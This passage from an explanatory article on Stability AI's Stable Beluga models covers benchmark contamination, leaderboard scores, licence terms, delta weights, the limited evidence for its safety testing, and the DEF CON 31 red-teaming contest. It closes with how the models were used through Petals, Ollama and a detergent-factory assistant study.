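The merged model outscored both of its parent models on every test except HellaSwag, without further training. Lee and colleagues took the TruthfulQA gains as a sign that merging broadened the models' knowledge. The MMLU results give little support to that idea, since the merged model scored only 0.6 points higher than Stable Beluga 13B on MMLU, which has far more factual questions than TruthfulQA.

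### Whether the models had seen the questions

A model that has seen the test questions during training can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, a problem researchers call contamination. Stability AI said the benchmarks it filtered out of its training data included ARC's harder set and other tests from the leaderboard and GPT4All. This filtering was necessary because the collections it drew on evidently contained benchmark questions.

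Stability AI's filtering may not have been enough, because the company described removing examples by where they came from, which would miss a copy of a test question in some other dataset. Lee and colleagues compared questions by meaning, and removed every training question that was more than 80% similar to a test question. They then examined the matches by hand. One training question was how many edges a complete graph with 10 vertices has, and the matching test question was the same but began with a sentence of definition. Both questions in another pair required naming the largest organ of the human body, but the listed answer was "epidermis" for one and "skin" for the other. Lee and colleagues counted only near-exact copies as true leaks, and found 77 in a popular collection of mathematics problems and 71 in a science dataset that they decided not to use.

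Nobody outside Stability AI could run this search on the Stable Beluga data, because the company did not release its 600,000 examples. Lee and colleagues had a policy of not merging their work with models trained on contaminated data, but they gave models whose data was not public "the benefit of the doubt".

There is no direct evidence that Stable Beluga 2 was trained on test questions, but suspicion of the leaderboard was widespread, and much of it concerned TruthfulQA. Interconnects quotes an analyst from the newsletter SemiAnalysis who accused developers of fine-tuning on that test's answers and then claiming success. Interconnects replied that the leaderboard's users reported suspicious models and that all the evaluation data was public. Those safeguards work best against crude cheating, and a few hundred accidental copies of test questions among 600,000 examples would be much harder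 to notice from the scores.

Filtering the fine-tuning data also doesn't remove benchmark questions that may have been in the original training data of Meta's base model. Those questions could have raised Stable Beluga 2's scores relative to GPT-3.5's, but not relative to those of Platypus2-70B, which started from the same weights.

### Later tests

Hugging Face later added three tests to the original four. *Adding Evaluation Results*, an automated record by leaderboard-pr-bot on Stable Beluga 2's page, repeats the original scores and gives 82.95 for Winogrande (which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to), 50.28 for the reading test DROP, and 35.86 for the maths test GSM8K. OpenAI had reported 57.1 for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Stable Beluga 2's score is low for a model whose makers advertised its mathematical problem-solving, but a fault in the leaderboard's version of the test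 may well have reduced it. The software stopped reading an answer at the first colon, which penalised wordy models, and Stable Beluga 2 had learned from long explanations.

In 2024, Hugging Face replaced all the tests. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human scores on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, so those tests no longer separated good models from better ones. It also found signs of contamination in newer models, particularly on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, which some developers had included in their fine-tuning data. The new tests were harder, and Hugging Face changed the scoring so that guessing earned nothing:

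new score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (100 − guessing score)

Stable Beluga 2 averaged 22.67 on the new tests, according to a second record from leaderboard-pr-bot. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the best model at the relaunch and almost the same size, averaged 43.02. Stable Beluga 2 did best on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning problems, with 41.26. It scored 8.84 on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions that experts wrote to be hard for non-experts. Without the adjustment, that score is about 32% correct, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 3.55 on the hardest competition mathematics problems.

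By then Stable Beluga 2 was a year old. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard itself in March 2025, when its employee burtenshaw recommended a list of successors. Epoch AI still tracks Llama 2 70B, the base model for Stable Beluga 2. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, Llama 2 70B scores 106, GPT-4 scores 122 and the best current model scores 173.

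## What users were allowed to do, how safety was tested, and who used the models

### The terms in the first week

Stability AI first offered both models under the Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 licence, which lets people copy and adapt a work for non-commercial purposes if they credit its author. The licence appears on the original card for FreeWilly1, in Stability AI's *StableBeluga1-Delta*, and on the early card for FreeWilly2. Both cards also limited the models to research, a stricter limit than the licence sets. Under the licence alone, a charity could use the models in its daily work without doing any research.

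FreeWilly2 came with a second set of terms, the Llama 2 documents in Stability AI's repository, because Meta required anyone distributing a modified Llama 2 to pass on its licence. Stability AI deleted these documents on 28 July, but one copy of the licence seems to have remained. The company uploaded a file called "LLAMA 2 LICENSE" that same day, and the file's history shows no deletion.

Stability AI documented the licence change inconsistently. On 27 July it rewrote the card's warnings about risk but left the Creative Commons licence in place, and only a later version of the card names the new licence. It also uploaded four licence files to Stable Beluga 1's page on 27 July but deleted them the same day, and that model's later card still lists the Creative Commons licence. However, the announcement put both models under the new licence, and the licence itself covers both.

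Anyone who downloaded Stable Beluga 1 therefore had two contradictory sets of terms. A Creative Commons licence is irrevocable for people who keep to its conditions, but Stability AI described its own licence as revocable.

### The licence of 27 July

Stability AI's *Stable Beluga Non-Commercial Community License Agreement* (2023) is short and closely follows the wording of Meta's licence for Llama 2. Its first clause lets users copy and distribute the models and make derivative works, free of charge and anywhere in the world, "for purposes other than commercial or production use". The licence defines neither term, but the exclusion of production use probably rules out some uses that make no money, such as a public library running the model as a help desk.

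The same clause makes the permission revocable, a word that Meta's licence does not use. However, the termination clause lists only one ground, a breach by the user, so it is unclear whether Stability AI could have withdrawn the models from someone who had followed every rule. After termination, the user must delete the models and stop using them.

Anyone who distributes the models or their own versions of them must include the licence and a notice. The licence is called the "Stability Beluga Research License" in the notice and the "Stable Beluga Research License" in the announcement, and neither matches the title of the document. The licence also uses a different name for the models, which it defines as "Stability Beluga 1 and 2". That definition leaves out the 7B and 13B models, which Stability AI uploaded on the day the licence is dated.

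Users also had to obey Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2, which forbids uses such as fraud and weapons development. Stability AI applied the policy to both models, although Stable Beluga 1 was based on the first LLaMA rather than Llama 2. A developer can attach any conditions it likes to its own work, and Stability AI may have wanted one document for both models.

The rest of the licence mostly protects Stability AI. The company offered the models "as is", accepted no liability for losses, and left users to judge whether a use was appropriate. Users own the derivative works they make, but they lose the licence if they sue Stability AI for infringement over the models. They must also cover Stability AI's costs if their breach of the terms leads someone else to make a claim against the company.

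In a post titled *Highly Restrictive Licensing* on Stable Beluga 2's discussion page, the user cognisant complained about the ban on commercial use. The user asked whether start-ups had any way to use the model and called it "rather perverse" to fine-tune a permissively licensed model and then forbid all commercial use. The user suggested a conditional commercial licence, from which Stability AI could profit later, and predicted that such models would soon be obsolete anyway. The complaint has some merit, because Meta let companies use Llama 2 commercially unless they had more than 700 million monthly users, so most start-ups had more freedom with the base model than with Stability AI's version. However, Stability AI had presented the models as research experiments from the start.

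### Open access and open source

Stability AI called the models "open access", meaning that anyone could download the weights. Several reports called them "open source" instead. The Decoder used that term in its headline but explained in the article that the licence was non-commercial. The newsletter The Rundown AI also called the two models open source, in Cheung (2023), *Stability AI releases 2 new ChatGPT competitors*.

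Under the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition, an open source software licence may not exclude any field of use, including business. Neither of Stable Beluga's licences meets this definition. Stability AI also did not release the 600,000 training examples, so other developers could study and modify the finished models but could not rebuild them. "Open access" was a more accurate label than "open source", and the company deserves some credit for using it consistently.

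### Why Stable Beluga 1 came as a delta

Three invented weights show why the delta for Stable Beluga 1 is useless without LLaMA 65B.

| Weight | LLaMA 65B | Stable Beluga 1 | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Second | −1.10 | −1.06 | +0.04 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Someone with only the last column cannot tell whether the first weight should be 0.49 or 7.49, and a model built from those small numbers would produce nonsense. Adding the column's first number to LLaMA 65B's 0.52 gives the correct weight, 0.49.

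The delta is as large as the full model because it has one number for every weight. Stability AI lists it as 14 files totaling about 130 gigabytes, which is what 65 billion weights take up at two bytes each.

Stability AI probably used a delta for legal reasons. Meta had given the original LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, and did not allow them to pass the weights on. A delta let Stability AI publish its own changes without publishing Meta's model. Llama 2's licence allowed redistribution, so Stability AI could publish Stable Beluga 2's full weights. Stability AI did not give this explanation, but it fits the earlier chatbot StableVicuna, which the European Open Source AI Index also records as a delta over the first LLaMA.

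The delta was a weak barrier in practice because copies of LLaMA 65B were already circulating outside Meta's control. The sample code for Petals, a program discussed below, had pointed to one such copy on an unofficial Hugging Face account.

### Rights in the teachers' answers

Neither licence settles whether Stability AI was entitled to train on its teacher models' answers. Stability AI did not name the teachers, so nobody outside the company can be certain whose terms applied. The configuration file it uploaded with Stable Beluga 1 contains the name of an internal folder, "65B_10p_packed_gpt4_HF". The "10p" may refer to the dataset being 10% the size of Orca's, and "gpt4" suggests that at least some of the answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4. The folder name is not proof, however, and nothing in it points to a second teacher.

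If Stability AI trained the models on GPT-4 output, OpenAI's terms would have been relevant, because in 2023 they barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A breach would mainly have been a matter between OpenAI and Stability AI. Users had little protection if a dispute reached them, since Stability AI's licence disclaims any warranty that the models don't infringe others' rights.

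The wider argument over distillation, or training on another model's answers, was still going on in late 2026. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, American officials warned that some large-scale collection of model outputs by Chinese developers could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict it in their terms.

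### The evidence for harmlessness

Stability AI wrote that it conducted internal red-teaming "to ensure the model remains polite and harmless". It did not publish the prompts its testers tried, the number of testers, or how often the models gave a harmful answer. Without those details, readers cannot tell how long the testing took or whether it led to any changes.

Little in the training method supports Stability AI's claim that it had optimised the models for harmlessness. Developers usually do that by training on examples of refusals or on people's judgments about which answer is safer, but Stability AI described neither. In its early model cards, the company said only that the dataset helped to steer the base models towards "safer" text, and that fine-tuning could not remove all bias and toxicity. Some of the teacher models' answers may well have included refusals, which the student models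 would have learned to imitate, but Stability AI did not say so.

The sample code for both models includes the same instruction to be safe and do nothing illegal, though only the card for Stable Beluga 1 follows the Alpaca format. Such an instruction can make a model more cautious, but it is ordinary text in the user's own program, so anyone can delete it.

From 27 July the cards carried a longer warning. Stability AI wrote that testing so far had been in English and "has not covered, nor could it cover all scenarios", that nobody could predict the model's outputs, and that developers should run their own safety tests before deploying an application. The passage is almost word for word the warning on Meta's card for Llama 2, with "Beluga" in place of the Llama 2 name, so readers can learn very little from it about what Stability AI itself tested. The advice about deployment is also odd, because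 the licence barred production use.

Stability AI did not publish a comparison of harmful answers from Stable Beluga 2, plain Llama 2 70B and Meta's chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback on safety. Giving all three models the same few hundred harmful requests and counting the harmful answers from each would have been simple and much more informative.

### Stable Chat and DEF CON 31

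The announcement had asked the public to help with red-teaming. But Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Chat, research preview and participation in DEF CON AI Village* (2023) that a 70-billion-parameter model needs far more computing power than most people have. So the company offered Stable Chat, a free website where people could talk to the model in a browser and flag any biased or harmful reply. It asked them not to use the site for commercial or real-world work.

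Stability AI's post does not name the model, but The Decoder's *Chat your way to better AI safety with Stable Chat's research preview* and McKay's *Stability AI Launches Stable Chat Website Research Preview* both identify it as Stable Beluga. McKay adds that the site recorded all conversations and had a safety filter that users could turn on. The filter makes the feedback harder to interpret, because an answer flagged by someone who had it on would reflect both the model and the filter.

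Stability AI does not appear to have published what users flagged. Even a full list would be hard to interpret without the total number of conversations, since 200 harmful replies in 1,000 conversations is a far higher rate than 200 in a million.

The second initiative was a public contest at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, from 10 to 13 August 2023. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House article, described it as the first public red-teaming event for large language models. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Stability AI among the eight companies that supplied models, alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible. One challenge was to make a model invent a city or mountain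 range and insist that it existed. The 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations.

Stability AI had promised to enter its "best model", presumably Stable Beluga 2 at that time, but the contest yielded no public finding about it. According to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the dataset did not identify which company's model had produced each answer. The published success rates combine all eight models, including the 76% for attempts to produce faulty maths reported in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*.

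Those averages are a poor guide to any single entrant. The organisers noted that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. Stable Beluga 2 seems to belong with the research models, in which case the average probably makes it look safer than it was.

### What the press made of the release

Most early coverage closely followed the company's announcement. McKay, in *Stability AI's New FreeWilly Models are The Best Open Access LLMs*, repeated the claims about reasoning, law and mathematics and reported the internal red-teaming without asking for results. McKay also wrote that Stability AI's researchers had "independently verified" the scores, but the independent check came from Hugging Face.

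Cheung went further and told readers that the release beat GPT-4 "in several aspects". There is little support for this in the leaderboard tests. On MMLU, for instance, GPT-4 had scored 86.4 and Stable Beluga 2 scored 68.8. The Decoder was more careful, noting that Llama 2 was still ahead on MMLU and describing Orca-style training as a way to beat models of similar size without matching the teacher model.

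### Petals and Ollama

The clearest sign of practical use came from Petals, free software from the BigScience research workshop that lets volunteers run a large model together. Stable Beluga 2 has 80 layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. No ordinary home computer could hold all of them at full precision. With Petals, one volunteer might load layers 1 to 10, another layers 11 to 20, and so on. A user's request passes through each computer in turn, and the last one returns the numbers that determine the next token. This process repeats for each token.

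The Petals developers said models of this size could run at up to six tokens a second. That is roughly four or five English words, fast enough for a chat. The main drawback is privacy, because strangers' computers process the text. The developers advised people with sensitive data to set up a private group.

In mid-2023 the Petals developers replaced the unofficial copy of LLaMA 65B in their introductory code with Stable Beluga 2 and added a link to its licence. They did not explain the choice, but convenience was probably a large part of the reason. People had to request access from Meta and log in with an approved account to run Llama 2 itself, whereas anyone could download Stable Beluga 2 at once. If so, the developers chose it more for Stability AI's open downloads than for the quality of its fine-tuning.

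Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, also offered Stable Beluga in 7B, 13B and 70B versions. Its page for the model shows a figure of 273,300, apparently the number of downloads. The figure is not broken down by size, and the sample code uses the smallest version, so Stable Beluga 2 may account for few of the downloads.

### A test in a detergent factory

Few independent tests of Stable Beluga 2 go beyond the standard benchmarks, and the most detailed one concerns usefulness rather than safety. Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues built an assistant for workers at a detergent factory (*Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*, 2024). When a worker asked a question, the software searched the factory's manuals and fault reports for relevant passages and gave them to a language model with the question. The researchers compared seven models on 20 questions,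 including one about the temperature at which a certain grease needed replacing. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Factuality | Completeness | Hallucinations | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 13 | 128 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90 | 90 | 5 | 89 |
| Stable Beluga 2 | 95 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5 | 95 | 0 | 69 |

Higher scores are better in the first two columns, and lower scores are better for hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the documents. Stable Beluga 2 scored close to GPT-4 and slightly above GPT-3.5 on factuality and completeness. It also gave the shortest answers of all seven models, which is a little surprising because it was trained on long explanations.

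The differences among the leading models are tiny. Each question was worth five points, so Stable Beluga 2 trailed GPT-4 on factuality by half a question and led GPT-3.5 by one. One person marked all the answers. The gap between Stable Beluga 2 and Llama 2 is larger, but some of it may not come from Stability AI's fine-tuning, because the researchers ran Llama 2 through a public demonstration page and could not match its settings to those of the other models.

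Kernan Freire and colleagues did not test how the models responded to harmful requests, but they reported a factory manager's worry that a wrong answer could put workers at risk. They saw an advantage in being able to run models like Stable Beluga 2 on a company's own machines without sending confidential documents elsewhere. However, Stable Beluga 2's licence barred commercial and production use, so the factory could not have used it on its production line.
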